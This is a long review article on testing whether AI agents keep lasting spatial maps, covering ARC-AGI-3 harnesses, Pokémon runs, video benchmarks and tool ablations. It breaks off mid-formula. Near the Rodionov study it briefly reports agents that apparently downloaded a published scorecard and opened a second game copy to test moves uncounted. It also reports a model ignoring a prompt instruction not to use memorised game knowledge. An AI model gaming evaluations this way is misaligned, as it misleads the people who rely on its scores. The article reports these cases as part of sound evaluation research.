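Astra selected what to record in its notes and, without being given a format, developed a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, a game where the player changes the lengths of coloured mechanisms, one note began "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1". It recorded the level, the rotation of a central hub and the length of each mechanism, identified by colour number. Another note listed the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A third mapped each operation to the coordinates of its button, for example "rotate=(49,18)".

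In a different game, wa30, Astra wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". This line records the time, the player's position in coordinates fixed to the grid, whether the player was carrying anything, and which way it was facing. An agent that keeps such a line correct has a small allocentric spatial belief that anybody can read.

In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "extraordinarily vindicating" that an OpenAI product explicitly creates and manipulates symbolic world models, an approach he had advocated for years. This is a considerable change from his 2025 argument that language models lack updatable models of the things they talk about. He still thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

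The examples don't show that the notes caused the success. Astra might have chosen its moves from the visible grid and written the notes as a by-product. One could test this by changing a single entry, such as the direction the player faces, and checking whether the next moves follow the false note. The scores suggest that notes alone were not enough, since Astra did much worse when it relied mainly on its own notes for information about earlier events. Either it left out things it later needed, or it wrote good notes in some games and poor ones in others.

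### Which harness is the fair test?

ARC Prize originally wanted no special harness on its official leaderboard. It argued that a system with general intelligence should not need outside help with each new task, just as its human testers started without preparation. It also had evidence that scores achieved with tailored software can be misleading. With a harness built by researchers at Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game, compared with zero without it, but it scored zero on another game with or without the harness. Such a high score partly reflects the intelligence of the people who designed the software.

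The Standard harness excludes this and gives every model the same conditions. Outsiders can also read its memory, but not the reasoning state that the adapter preserves.

OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with retained reasoning and compaction, and that customers use them that way, so removing both tests the models under conditions that never occur in practice. The human testers also kept their own thoughts between key presses, so a harness that erases a model's reasoning doesn't really give humans and models the same test.

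The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet largely accepted the point in July. He would still exclude harnesses built for the benchmark, but he considers it fair to use general settings that are available to every customer. He conceded that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize has since decided to publish both results and name the harness.

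The Provider Adapter is the better test for a ceiling. The claim is that language models will fail however well they are equipped with memory, and a test without ordinary memory features cannot support it. The Standard harness is more useful for the narrower question of how well a model decides for itself what to write down, a skill an agent will need if it has to keep a map for weeks.

### The standing in November 2026

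The record on the official leaderboard before Astra was 30.2%, which Claude Opus 5 had set in July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, several models had come close to the maximum with the Provider Adapter, but none had done so on the Standard harness. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives these figures:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
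| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Fable's adapter score is the exception. ARC Prize's *Results* reports it without naming the harness, but the score is too far above Fable's Standard result to have come from the same harness. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had put that Standard result at 79% earlier in November.

The three models score within three points of each other with the adapter and more than 30 points apart without it. Their order also changes. Fable leads on the Standard harness and Gemini 4 Argon comes last, although Gemini kept by far the best maps of the simulated buildings in La Malfa and colleagues' study. A model can evidently be good at using a long history and much worse at choosing what to save from it.

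### What the games leave out

ARC Prize has said from the start that it does not treat a perfect score as proof of general intelligence. It lists as limitations the games' tightly bounded format, deterministic rules, and closed-ended mechanics and goals. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, and there is always a definite way to win.

A game differs from a building in almost every respect that matters for a lasting map. Each action in a game returns a fresh view of the grid, so the test depends more on remembering rules than on remembering places that are out of sight. Coordinates are exact whole numbers, so position errors do not build up as they do for a robot. Objects never move while the agent is away, and the agent can think for as long as it wants without the game changing. Most people who finish a game do so in minutes.

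So the scores near 100% show that language models can learn how an unfamiliar world works and use what they have learned, but they provide little evidence about whether a model can remember a hospital for a month.

### When a low score counts towards a ceiling

A low score should count as evidence of a ceiling only after testers have varied the memory settings. They should keep the weights, tasks and prompt fixed and run the model under four conditions: with its reasoning discarded and its history truncated, with its reasoning retained, with compaction as well, and with a file in which it can write and revise its own notes. They should change one setting at a time, repeat each run, and report the costs. If the score jumps, the original result mostly reflected the harness. If it stays low in every condition, the model is the more likely cause.

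Two of the exploration studies discussed earlier partly separated the model's limits from those of its memory settings. La Malfa and colleagues compared runs with and without a program that kept the map, and Liu and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Terra did badly mainly once the evidence had left the context window. Finding out what Terra can do would require another run with better storage.

The rule also applies to small models, whose results still look like those of spring 2026. In the autumn, Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.82% on ARC-AGI-3, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small 2.55%, Meta's Muse Spark Open 0.42% and Inception's Mercury 3 Preview 0.17%. These scores don't establish that only very large models can learn such games, because ARC Prize lists one score for each of these models without naming the harness, and changing the harness raised a single model's score from 17.5% to 98.0%, as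 shown above. Inkling 2 Small also scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test with fixed puzzles, so it can infer unfamiliar rules from examples.

An entry in the 2026 ARC Prize contest, where systems must run offline on limited hardware, suggests caution. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, heavily compressed to run on one graphics card. The agent tried short batches of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts to files that survived when the context window changed. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard within nine hours, with no training on the test games.

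That entry does not isolate the effect of memory, because the agent could also write and run code, and one of the submissions used weights that Frieder had trained further with reinforcement learning. He credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. Other teams have taken the use of code further on the public games. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a runnable program. Testing whether Haiku or Inkling is too small for these games would require running it with its reasoning retained and its history compacted, but without letting it write or run code.

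## Testing whether a map lasts for hours in an unfamiliar place

Unlike the ARC-AGI-3 games, a test of persistence must show the agent only a small part of a large place at a time, and must run long enough that early observations have left the context window by the time the agent needs them. The agent can then use only its notes to recall them.

Large worlds take a lot of work to build, so testers mostly use existing ones. Many of these have published maps and guides, which language models see in training. An agent that finds its way for hours may therefore have built its own map or may be recalling a published one.

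### Pokémon, from helper tools to screenshots

Pokémon games became the best-known long test in 2025. The player walks through towns, forests and caves, sees only the nearest squares, and earns badges by beating eight local champions.

Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 35,000 actions, or about 140 hours, to earn three badges in Pokémon Red. An average person finishes the whole game in 26 hours, as Julian Bradshaw noted in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025). Claude was slow even though its harness included a knowledge base, a second copy of Claude that criticised the entries, and tools for interacting with the game. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025 with more elaborate help. Claude Opus 4.5 later got much further than 3.7 Sonnet, but spent about 50,000 steps in one office building and 112,000 in one mansion, where it couldn't work out which switches opened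 which barriers.

Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026, using a harness that still marked the squares it could walk on. In June, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or extra data from the game. Anthropic did not publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost.

The blogger Qingze Hu tried to reproduce the result in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026). Hu argues that Anthropic's harness must have kept notes or summaries, since no context window holds a whole game. Hu's own harness gives the model one screenshot per turn along with its notes, and lets it press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns the model writes a summary, and the harness deletes the screenshots and the rest of the history. This happens about 100 times over 2,000 turns. If the model walks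 past a building on turn 456, by turn 480 it has at most a written description of the building.

Notes can preserve mistakes too. In an early run, a small model wrote "All movement directions fail" and followed that note rather than what the screen showed for its remaining roughly 1,800 turns.

### What Fable 5 already knew

In July 2026, Fable 5 won its first badge in a Chinese translation of FireRed on turn 1,785, at a cost of $65.40. Hu was ready to report a successful replication before reading the model's reasoning.

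On turn 78, the model wrote in its notes that it should go to Viridian City, collect an item called Oak's Parcel and take it back to Professor Oak. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219. It also used the English names of towns and people in its notes and reasoning, although the screen showed only Chinese. Hu had instructed the model in the prompt, in capital letters, not to rely on memorised knowledge of Pokémon games.

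In August, Fable 5 did even better on Pokémon Sapphire, another well-documented game. *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu, 2026) reports that it won its first badge at about turn 1,110. It again wrote down much of the route in advance. It never checked which game it was playing, and it called the game Ruby, Sapphire's near-twin, throughout its notes. Hu had loosened the rules on notes and button presses by then, which probably explains some of the speed.

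Published guides alone are not enough. *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone* (2026) describes a run with the same harness and translation and nearly the same number of actions. Kimi K3, a different company's model, won no badge and got only as far as Fable 5 had by about turn 700. Fable 5 itself failed on Pokémon Crystal, which also has plenty of guides. It played 763 turns, started over several times, and never got past one early road. Its reasoning showed that it knew which town to head for but not the detailed route.

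### The same model without a guide

For the main comparison, Hu gave Fable 5 another 2,000 turns on Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026 and essentially absent from the training data. Hu (2026), in *The Brave Wanderer*, sets the two runs side by side:

| Measure | FireRed | Fan-made game |
|---|---|---|
| Content covered, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
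| Time taken | 6 h 45 min | 8 h 43 min |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Tokens written | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Uses of the word "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |
| Updates to the notes | 68 | 66 |

The model covered about a third as much of the game, at higher cost. It kept notes just as diligently, and a similar share of the screens it saw were repeats, which suggests that it was not just walking in circles.

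In the clearest failure, the model stood in a town centre on turn 456, described a "PokeCenter-like building" in front of it, and walked on. When it received a quest on turn 1,570, it correctly noted that the person it needed was at the Pokémon Center on that island, but then went back to the base where it had started. On turn 1,968 its notes still listed an "unexplored" staircase that might lead to the town.

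Hu concludes that the bottleneck is turning pixels into a map, but the account doesn't show at which step the model lost track of the town. The model may never have recorded the building's position, or it may have dropped the entry in a later rewrite, as in the belief drift seen in shorter tests. Hu archived every turn, so anyone could look for the town in each version of the notes.

The model learned that it could cross light blue water but not dark blue water. It also kept a list of dead ends and created a "MAP" entry that described which floor pads in a garage led north and which led back south. It could describe how a few rooms connected, but it never combined the base, the town and the paths between them into a usable map of the island.

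### How much the comparison shows

Each game had only one run, and runs like these can vary a lot. Hu also acknowledges that the new game is harder, with a maze near the start where FireRed has a quiet village. Measuring progress in human playing time partly corrects for this, because a maze slows people down too. But the playing times are estimates, and a maze may be harder for a model than for a person.

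The raw count of "blocked" exaggerates the difference because it comes from the model's own prose, and the model wrote 80% more prose in the second game. The word appeared 3.4 times as often in that game, but only about 1.9 times as often per token.

A guide also gives the plot, so a player who has read it knows what to do next as well as where to go. Some of the lost progress in the new game probably came from not knowing the goal. The place was not entirely new either, because the player's base reuses a warehouse from the official FireRed, and the model recalled that the original had doors with passwords.

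Hu plans to remove the difference in difficulty by running FireRed with a shuffled map. The graphics, rules and story would stay the same, but the towns and paths would be in different places. No result seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

In that experiment, the model's memory of the original map would mislead it on the shuffled one, so a bad score could mean either that it cannot build a new map or that it cannot stop relying on the old one. Telling the model at the start of a third run that somebody has rearranged the world could separate these two explanations. The fan-made game would also be worth repeating with Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, which led on ARC-AGI-3's Standard harness.

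### Hours of video

Video tests remove the plot and the controls. The model only watches and then answers questions.

*Cambrian-S* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which LeCun and Li co-authored, introduced two such tests, together called VSI-SUPER. For the recall test, annotators used an image editor to insert an odd object, such as a teddy bear, at four places in a video tour of a home. The researchers joined this video to other tours to make recordings of 10 minutes to 4 hours, then asked for the order in which the bear had appeared at the four places. For the counting test, they joined tours of different rooms into videos of up to two hours and asked, for example, how many chairs there were in total.

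Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 41.5% on recall in one-hour videos and 10.9 out of 100 on counting. The recall questions had four answer options, so guessing would score 25%, and 41.5% is 22% of the way from there to a perfect score. The model's counts levelled off at a small number however many objects there were. Two-hour videos did not fit into its context window of about a million tokens.

The researchers also trained their own model, Cambrian-S, on 590,000 spatial questions. It scored 67.5% on VSI-Bench, but its recall fell from 38.3% on 10-minute videos to 6% on one-hour videos and zero on longer ones. Forgetting alone can't explain the 6% score, because a model that remembered nothing and guessed would get 25%. The model probably failed because the videos were much longer than the inputs it had trained on.

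Yang and colleagues then added a part that predicts an encoding of the next frame. The system treats a frame as surprising when the prediction is badly wrong. It keeps surprising frames in full and compresses the frames it predicted well. With this memory, recall stayed at 40% or more for videos of up to an hour. For counting, the system started a new segment at each surprising frame, counted the objects in each segment and added the counts.

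### Two shortcuts in VSI-SUPER

*Solving Spatial Supersensing Without Spatial Supersensing* (Udandarao, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) showed that neither test requires a map. Its program uses a small network that measures how well a picture matches a phrase. The program processes each frame separately, keeps the four that best match "teddy bear", and checks which of them shows a bed, a sink and so on. It has no language model and no representation of the rooms, yet it scored 98.3% on 10-minute videos and about 95% on 4-hour ones.

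To test counting, researchers played the same video several times in a row. Repeating the video doesn't change the number of different chairs, but Cambrian-S's score fell from 42% to 3.6% with two repeats and to zero with five, because it counted the same chairs again each time a room reappeared. No room reappears in the original test, so adding up the counts from each segment works there.

The Cambrian-S team replied that a model should process the video before it receives the question, whereas the matching program is told from the start to look for a bear. That is a fair objection to the program, but the test is still flawed, because a program could store an encoding of every frame and search them after receiving the question. At one frame per second, four hours of video contain only 14,400 frames. The team accepted the criticism of the counting test and said it had left out repeated scenes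 at first because they make the problem much harder.

A lasting map should let a model recognise a place on its second visit. A test of persistence that never returns the model to the same room therefore leaves out the most important case.

Scores on the original tests have risen only modestly. *HIMMEL* (2026), which describes a compact way of encoding motion in video, reports 52.0% on recall and 20.2 on counting. Without the new encoding, its underlying model scored 50.7% and 18.5.

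### Longer, unedited recordings

Gu, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spatial Supersensing in the Wild*, replaced the joined clips with 442 unedited videos of streets, shops, stations and other places, the longest more than four hours. Their questions cover which way the camera was moving, the order in which it visited four places, the order in which certain objects first or last appeared, and how many objects of one kind there were.

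Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 overall and GPT-5.4 scored 34.5, while random guessing would get 25 on every task except counting. Gemini did much better at putting places in order, getting it right 63.8% of the time even though the query pictures showed the places from a new angle. No other model did clearly better than guessing on that task.

Gu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to keep track of the world as videos get longer. The open models' scores did fall with length, but GPT-5.4 scored 32.8 on videos under 10 minutes and 35.1 on those over two hours. Most models also received only 128 frames per video, which is one every two minutes in the longest recording. A model can't remember a shop that appeared only between two frames, and 128 frames fit easily into a context window, so the test involves little forgetting for these models. But missing frames aren't the whole problem, since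 one version of Cambrian-S did no better with a continuous stream (32.9) than with 128 frames (33.4).

The questions about first and last appearances are more informative because both use the same frames. Cambrian-S answered 50.7% correctly for first appearances and 30.0% for last appearances, and a Qwen model showed nearly the same gap. The models seem to record an object once and then fail to update that record. Training could also contribute to the gap if the training questions mostly asked about first appearances.

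Some researchers are trying to build the missing memory into the network. In *Spatial-TTT*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) update some of a model's weights while it processes video. After each stretch of video, a training step makes a small inner network better at reproducing the features of that stretch, and the model can later query this inner network. The memory stays the same size however long the video lasts. On the unedited recordings, a version with about two billion parameters scored 35.9 on counting, close to Gemini's 38.2, but did no better than chance at putting places in order.

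Plain-text notes also help a little. *See, Remember, Explore* (2026) describes a system whose score on questions about streaming video rose from 58.1 to 60.9 when it regularly condensed what it had seen into short descriptions. *LongSpace* (2026) is another test for such systems, with 159 hours of room tours and questions about recalling routes and noticing changes.

### Tying memories to places

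Many agents store memories as text and search for the entry that best matches the current question. This fails when two places have the same description. *What Spatial Memory Must Store* (Kwon and Bang, 2026) measured how much coordinates help agents in a 3D world built from blocks. When two memories had identical text, searching by coordinates found the right one in all 150 trials, while searching by text found it 53% of the time.

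They also tested ways to determine whether an agent could see a given target from where it stood. For 849 targets behind a wall, checking only whether the target lay in the agent's direction of view gave the wrong answer every time, because this check ignored walls. A short program that follows the straight line to the target and checks for solid blocks was right 98.2% of the time. Kwon and Bang admit that this result is nearly a tautology, since working out what a wall hides requires knowing where the wall is.

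When a language model received the coordinates of the agent, target and wall as text, it judged visibility correctly in 99% of 200 trials, as accurately as the line-tracing program. With text descriptions that lacked coordinates, it did no better than guessing. Written notes can therefore hold this kind of spatial knowledge if they include positions.

How the agent searches its memories also matters. In another experiment, the store held 120 memories of eight activities, each carried out at 15 places, with the place names removed. Searching by text alone put the right memory among the top five a third of the time. The system's standard formula, which also weighed how near, recent and important each memory was, did slightly worse (30%). Using only text and nearness, weighted equally, raised the success rate to 83%. Recency and importance were irrelevant to the question and pushed the right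 memory down the list.

Agents were better at heeding warnings about an object when the system attached the warning to that object. Looking up the warning by the object's name worked just as well as looking it up by location, so coordinates do not explain every benefit. The researchers ran these small, scripted pilots on their own platform and assumed that walls never move.

The block world supplied exact coordinates, but the Pokémon agent had none. It would have had to track its position by counting its steps from screenshots, in a game where pressing a button does nothing if a wall is in the way. Hu asks whether text can represent a map at all. One could test this by repeating the fan-made game and giving the agent its coordinates but no other new information. If it stopped losing track of the town, the difficulty would be working out positions rather than writing them down.

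### Telling a remembered map from a new one

Testers can first check the log of a run for names that appear in the notes before they appear on the screen, as Oak's Parcel did. Such names must have come from training. Finding none proves less, because a model can follow a remembered route without mentioning it. Testers can also question the model about the layout before it starts to play. Hu suggests such a quiz on obscure details of FireRed, to compare what different models remember.

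Changing something during the test gives stronger evidence, because the two explanations then predict different behaviour:

| Change | If the agent remembers a guide | If the agent built its own map |
|---|---|---|
| Erase the places from its notes halfway | It carries on much as before | It gets lost and has to explore again |
| Rearrange the world before the start | It heads for the old locations | It does about as well as on the original |
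| Block a familiar path in a new world | No guide covers the detour | It finds another way through places it has seen |

The first test should leave the agent's goals and inventory in its notes. Otherwise, a failure could come from losing the plan rather than the map. A program can generate a new world for each run, so that no guide to it exists. The agent should visit two places by separate routes, then travel directly between them after its observations of both have left the context window. A list of past moves won't include the direct route, but the agent can work out which way to go from a map with positions.

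## Measuring what code and other tools add

The Pokémon agent that lost track of a town had only screenshots and its own notes. A developer could have given it a vision program that measures distances, a database of positions, or a Python interpreter for writing its own simulation of the game. These tools make up for different weaknesses, but a score "with tools" often combines their effects, so testers should change one tool at a time, as with memory settings.

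### Tools for seeing

*SpatialCLI* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models four specialist vision tools. One draws boxes around named objects, one traces their outlines, one estimates depth in metres, and one estimates which way an object faces or how the camera moved. With these tools, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 48.8% to 72.9% on the researchers' own test, but only from 70.3% to 72.1% on MindCube.

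The first gain probably overstates how much the tools help, because specialist vision models supplied the evidence for that test's questions, and the researchers dropped questions where the evidence was missing or inconsistent. Seeing each photograph better helps less on MindCube, where the hard part is combining the photographs.

A tool can also be wrong, so a good comparison includes a perfect version of it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this for imagined views in *Representing the Unseen*. They gave GPT-6.1 Sol one photograph of a building and an instruction to move somewhere, then asked it a question about the new viewpoint. The test had 622 such questions, each with four options.

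| What the model received besides the photograph | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.2% |
| The new view, as a world model generated it | 54.7% |
| The true new view | 66.1% |
| The true new view and a true panorama | 79.3% |

The generated view slightly lowered the model's accuracy, although the true view would have raised it by nine points. Without the third row, a tester might have concluded that the model cannot use extra views. But even the true view lowered accuracy on questions about which object is farthest away, from 68.4% to 58.2%. Adding a top-down map of the same place raised it to 75.5%.

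### Looking at imagined viewpoints

*MindJourney* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) popularized the idea of showing a model imagined views. It connected a language model to a video generator that takes a photograph and a camera movement and produces what the camera would see. The generator produces views for short moves forward and turns to either side. The language model rates each view twice, once for how much it helps answer the question and once for whether to explore further in that direction. The program saves the most helpful views and extends the most promising paths for up to three rounds. The language model then answers from the original photograph and the saved views.

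On 150 questions about real images, this raised accuracy from 67.3% to 82.6% for GPT-4.1 and from 74.6% to 84.7% for OpenAI's o1. GPT-4o also improved overall, but its accuracy on questions about how objects had moved fell from 85.0% to 69.6%. The generator only moves the camera, which may be why it didn't help with these questions, though there were few questions of each type. On real photographs, accuracy peaked after two rounds of imagined walking and fell after three, because the generated views got worse with distance.

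These models are old. The stronger GPT-6.1 Sol lost accuracy when it had to use a generated view, though its imagined walks were up to nine metres long and nothing filtered out bad pictures. An imagined view should help only if it is more reliable than what the model can work out alone, so a better model needs a better generator. Asking for fewer views also helps. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) describes a system that first judges whether the existing pictures are enough. It matched or beat fixed amounts of imagining with far fewer calls to the generator. A selection method by Zhao and colleagues brought GPT-6.1 Sol to 61.4%, four points above its score with no imagined view.

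### A map outside the model

In the next kind of system, software builds the map and the language model queries it. *SpaceMCP* (Izhac, Yoshida and Clark, 2026) reconstructs a room in 3D from a video and stores its objects, with their positions and sizes, in a scene graph. The model can query the distance between two objects, or the direction of the lamp from someone standing at the sofa and facing the door. This raised the score of Google's small Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite from 55.8% to 71.8% on VSI-Bench and from 34.3% to 49.2% on MMSI-Bench, a test with questions about sets of images from different viewpoints.

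Some of that gain comes from better measurements and some from the model's ability to request them. To separate the two, Izhac and colleagues put the same measurements in the prompt as text. The model then scored 61.7% and 41.4%, so the measurements alone account for less than half of each gain.

When the prompt contained only the positions of objects, the score on MMSI-Bench fell to 14.8%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the coordinates must have misled the model or disrupted how it gave its answers. In Theory of Space, by contrast, two larger models scored about 95% when given the true map. A bad result with a map in the prompt may therefore reflect the map's format, and testers should try at least one other format before attributing the result to the model.

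External maps have errors of their own. The SpaceMCP program treats two sightings within half a metre of each other as one object, so it tends to count a large table twice and to merge small objects that are close together. It scored 46.2 out of 100 on counting, while a small model with spatial training and no map scored 82.1.

*Denser Input, Worse Agent*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, provides the most direct evidence that a better map doesn't always lead to better answers. It builds on the results of Theory of Space by adding separate agents for perception and an external cognitive map. This reliably improved the recorded map across three frontier models, but the answers improved only for a sufficiently capable model. They didn't change for another model and got worse for the third.

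The paper attributes the difference to coverage, the share of the world's objects that ended up on the map. An incomplete map might do harm if the model treats it as complete. But three models are too few to locate a threshold, and the more capable ones may simply have explored more. Sending every model along the same scripted route would give them all the same coverage. If the weaker models then also benefited from the map, the threshold would be in exploration rather than in the ability to use a map.

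### A program that predicts the next screen

A coding agent can go further and write a world model, for example a Python program that predicts the next state of an ARC-AGI-3 game. It can then test a plan in the program before making real moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes an agent built around such a program, with a replay check that runs the recorded actions through the program and compares its predictions with what happened in the game.

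Suppose a game has a corridor of six cells. The player starts in cell 1, a red block is in cell 4, and the agent presses "right" three times. The agent's first program contains the rule "right moves the player one cell".

| Action | Recorded: player, block | First program | Revised program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 4 | 1, 4 | 1, 4 |
| Right | 2, 4 | 2, 4 | 2, 4 |
| Right | 3, 4 | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
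| Right | 4, 5 | 4, 4 (wrong) | 4, 5 |

The mismatch in the last row shows where the agent's rule fails. The agent adds "a player who walks into the block pushes it one cell", replays the record without using any moves in the game, and finds that everything matches.

The revised program can pass and still be wrong. The record contains no case where the block is already against the wall, so the program may push the block through the wall. The rule "the block jumps one cell on the third move" would also pass. Rodionov therefore had the agent regularly replace special cases with simpler general rules, which are more likely to hold in situations it hasn't seen.

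The real check replays every attempt since the first level and requires each predicted screen to match the recorded one in all 64×64 cells once any animation has finished. Another check tests whether the agent's planner can solve the completed levels inside the program.

### Four agents with the same tools

The original agent scored 58.12% on the 25 public games with GPT-5.5, but it combined so many features that nobody could tell which ones mattered. In July, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared four simpler agents. All four could write and run Python. They differed in what the instructions required them to maintain:

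- a description of the game in words;
- a description and a working program;
- the same, with regular prompts to simplify the program;
- the same again, with a fixed program structure and the replay check.

Each agent played each game once with each model and effort level. The scores use ARC-AGI-3's usual measure of efficiency:

| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | Simplified | Replay-checked |
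|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

The replay-checked agent came first in every row. If all four agents were equally good and the rows independent, it would do that about once in 256 tries. But some margins are tiny, single runs vary a lot, and one game can move an average over 25 games by up to four points. With GPT-5.5 at xhigh, the replay-checked agent scored 4.76 on the game r11l, where the text agent scored 90.56. Matching the text agent there would have raised its average by more than three points.

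Requiring a program but not the check helped little. With GPT-5.5, the text agent beat the plain program agent at both effort levels, perhaps because maintaining a simulator takes effort away from playing. The choice of model mattered more than these differences between agents. The average over all four agents rose from 34.4 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 72.5 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh.

The study can't fully isolate the effect of the replay check, because the agent that had it also received templates and helper programs. That agent also used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many price-weighted tokens as the text agent.

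Rodionov then ran updated versions of two of the agents with GPT-5.6 Sol. At xhigh effort, the replay-checked agent finished all 183 levels and scored 99.0, while the text agent left five levels unfinished and scored 92.3. At maximum effort, both finished every level and scored 98.8 and 96.0, respectively. The text agent took 10,111 actions, compared with a human baseline of 17,135. A strong enough model therefore doesn't need a maintained simulator, at least on these games.

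GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both came out after the games became public, so the games may have been in their training data. Rodionov hid the games' names and blocked web access. These precautions were justified because, in earlier versions of the test, one agent appears to have downloaded a published scorecard, and another seems to have opened a second copy of a game to try out moves without the moves counting. Agents with fewer instructions took such shortcuts more often. If the test had allowed them, the text agent would probably have gained the most, and the replay check would have looked useless.

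### Keeping the whole record

All four agents had Python, so the ablation does not measure the value of access to code. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both that and the value of a complete record. Its software writes every action and screen to a log file without summarising them. The agent searches the file with text-search commands or short Python scripts and loads only what it needs into its context window.

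On the public games, with at most 500 actions per game, GPT-5.5 scored 41.2% as a coding agent with the log and 24.0% without it. The average gain across frontier models was 18 points. Fox and colleagues also took tools away one group at a time. An agent that could only read files scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised this to 27.2%, then adding Python raised it to 38.3%, and adding file writing and editing raised it to 41.2%. A log is therefore of limited use to a model that can't run code on it.

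The method also used 4.2 to 5.8 times fewer tokens, weighted by price, than the strongest specialised harnesses. One of these was Rodionov's original agent, which scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5 under the same limit, in a single run per game. The saving is relative to those harnesses, not to an agent without a log.

Compaction loses details that may matter later, while a full log keeps them. When Fox and colleagues made Codex summarise its context after 64,000 tokens instead of 244,000, the agent with the log did no worse, but the agent without it did. Deleting all the agent's own notes and scripts after every turn lowered the score by half a point with the log and by four points without it.

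They also tested the log in NetHack, a dungeon game that reveals its map as the player explores. The agent played five games in a row with the same random seed and kept its log throughout. GPT-5.6's best progress score over the five games averaged 24.5%, compared with 13.5% without the log. NetHack is closer to a test of remembering a place than the ARC games are, but it also rewards learning how to fight and find food, so the gain doesn't measure map learning alone.

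Some of these agents built simulators without being told to. In the game m0r0, where the player steers two blocks through a maze at once, GPT-5.5 wrote a program of the rules and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%. Claude Fable 5 wrote its own replay check in another game. Rodionov's text agent could also write a script whenever it needed one, which may explain why it did so well. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports a similar finding. The team that won the contest's first milestone prize with a small open model found that hand-made tools hurt the model, which did better when it could improvise in Python.

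### Whose map is it?

Some people would say that a map in a Python file belongs to the file, and that the language model still has none. Deleting the file erases the knowledge, and the interpreter works out the consequences of each move rather than the model. The question of whether next-token prediction produces a world model is also about the network's weights, which don't change as the file improves.

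The first argument for counting a map stored in a file is that the definition of a world model does not specify where the representation is stored. In Rodionov's study, the model worked out the rules from its own observations, chose how to write them down, and revised them when a prediction failed. Similarly, a surveyor who needs a notebook to remember a building has still surveyed it. People who claim that language models will fail however well they are equipped also explicitly include tools in that claim, so they can't exclude a map because it is in a file.

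I would settle this case by case, by changing the model and keeping the tools.

On VSI-Bench, the three models that Izhac and colleagues tested scored between 54.8% and 61.6% without the scene graph and between 71.8% and 72.6% with it. When a 9-billion-parameter model does as well as a larger one, the quality of the map comes mostly from the vision software. On MMSI-Bench, the models' scores still ranged from 39.9% to 49.2%. Rodionov's replay-checked agent went from 39.2 to 74.8 with the same tools when only the model and its reasoning effort changed, so its performance depended mostly on the model.

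Another test is to take the tools away after training. Zhou and colleagues first trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, to imitate a larger model's use of the vision tools, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. Finally, they rewrote its successful tool sessions as ordinary reasoning and trained it to produce that reasoning without tools. Before this training, the model scored 29.3% on MindCube without tools and 47.2% with them. Afterwards, it scored 73.8% without tools and 84.6% with them.

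Most of the improvement was therefore in the weights, although a gain this large on one test should still be checked for learned shortcuts. Training on final answers alone brought the model to only 52.7% without tools on the researchers' own test, against 72.7% for the full method. *World2VLM* (2026) applies a similar idea to imagined views, training a model on a generator's pictures so that the model can answer without the generator.

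The transfer was uneven, however. On MMSI-Bench questions about the relative positions of two cameras, the trained Qwen model still depended on tools that others had built. It scored 53.8% with the tools and only 32.3% without them, up from 25.8% before training.

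## Measuring whether larger models and more data keep helping

The Qwen model that still needed outside tools to compare two camera positions has only 8 billion parameters. A larger model, or the same one with more training data, might not need them. Researchers study this by testing models of several sizes, plotting their errors and fitting a curve. The curve describes the sizes they tested, but people usually want predictions for much larger models, and those can depend more on the choice of curve than on the data.

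### A floor or a slow decline

The usual scaling curve is

loss = E + (C₀/C)ᵝ

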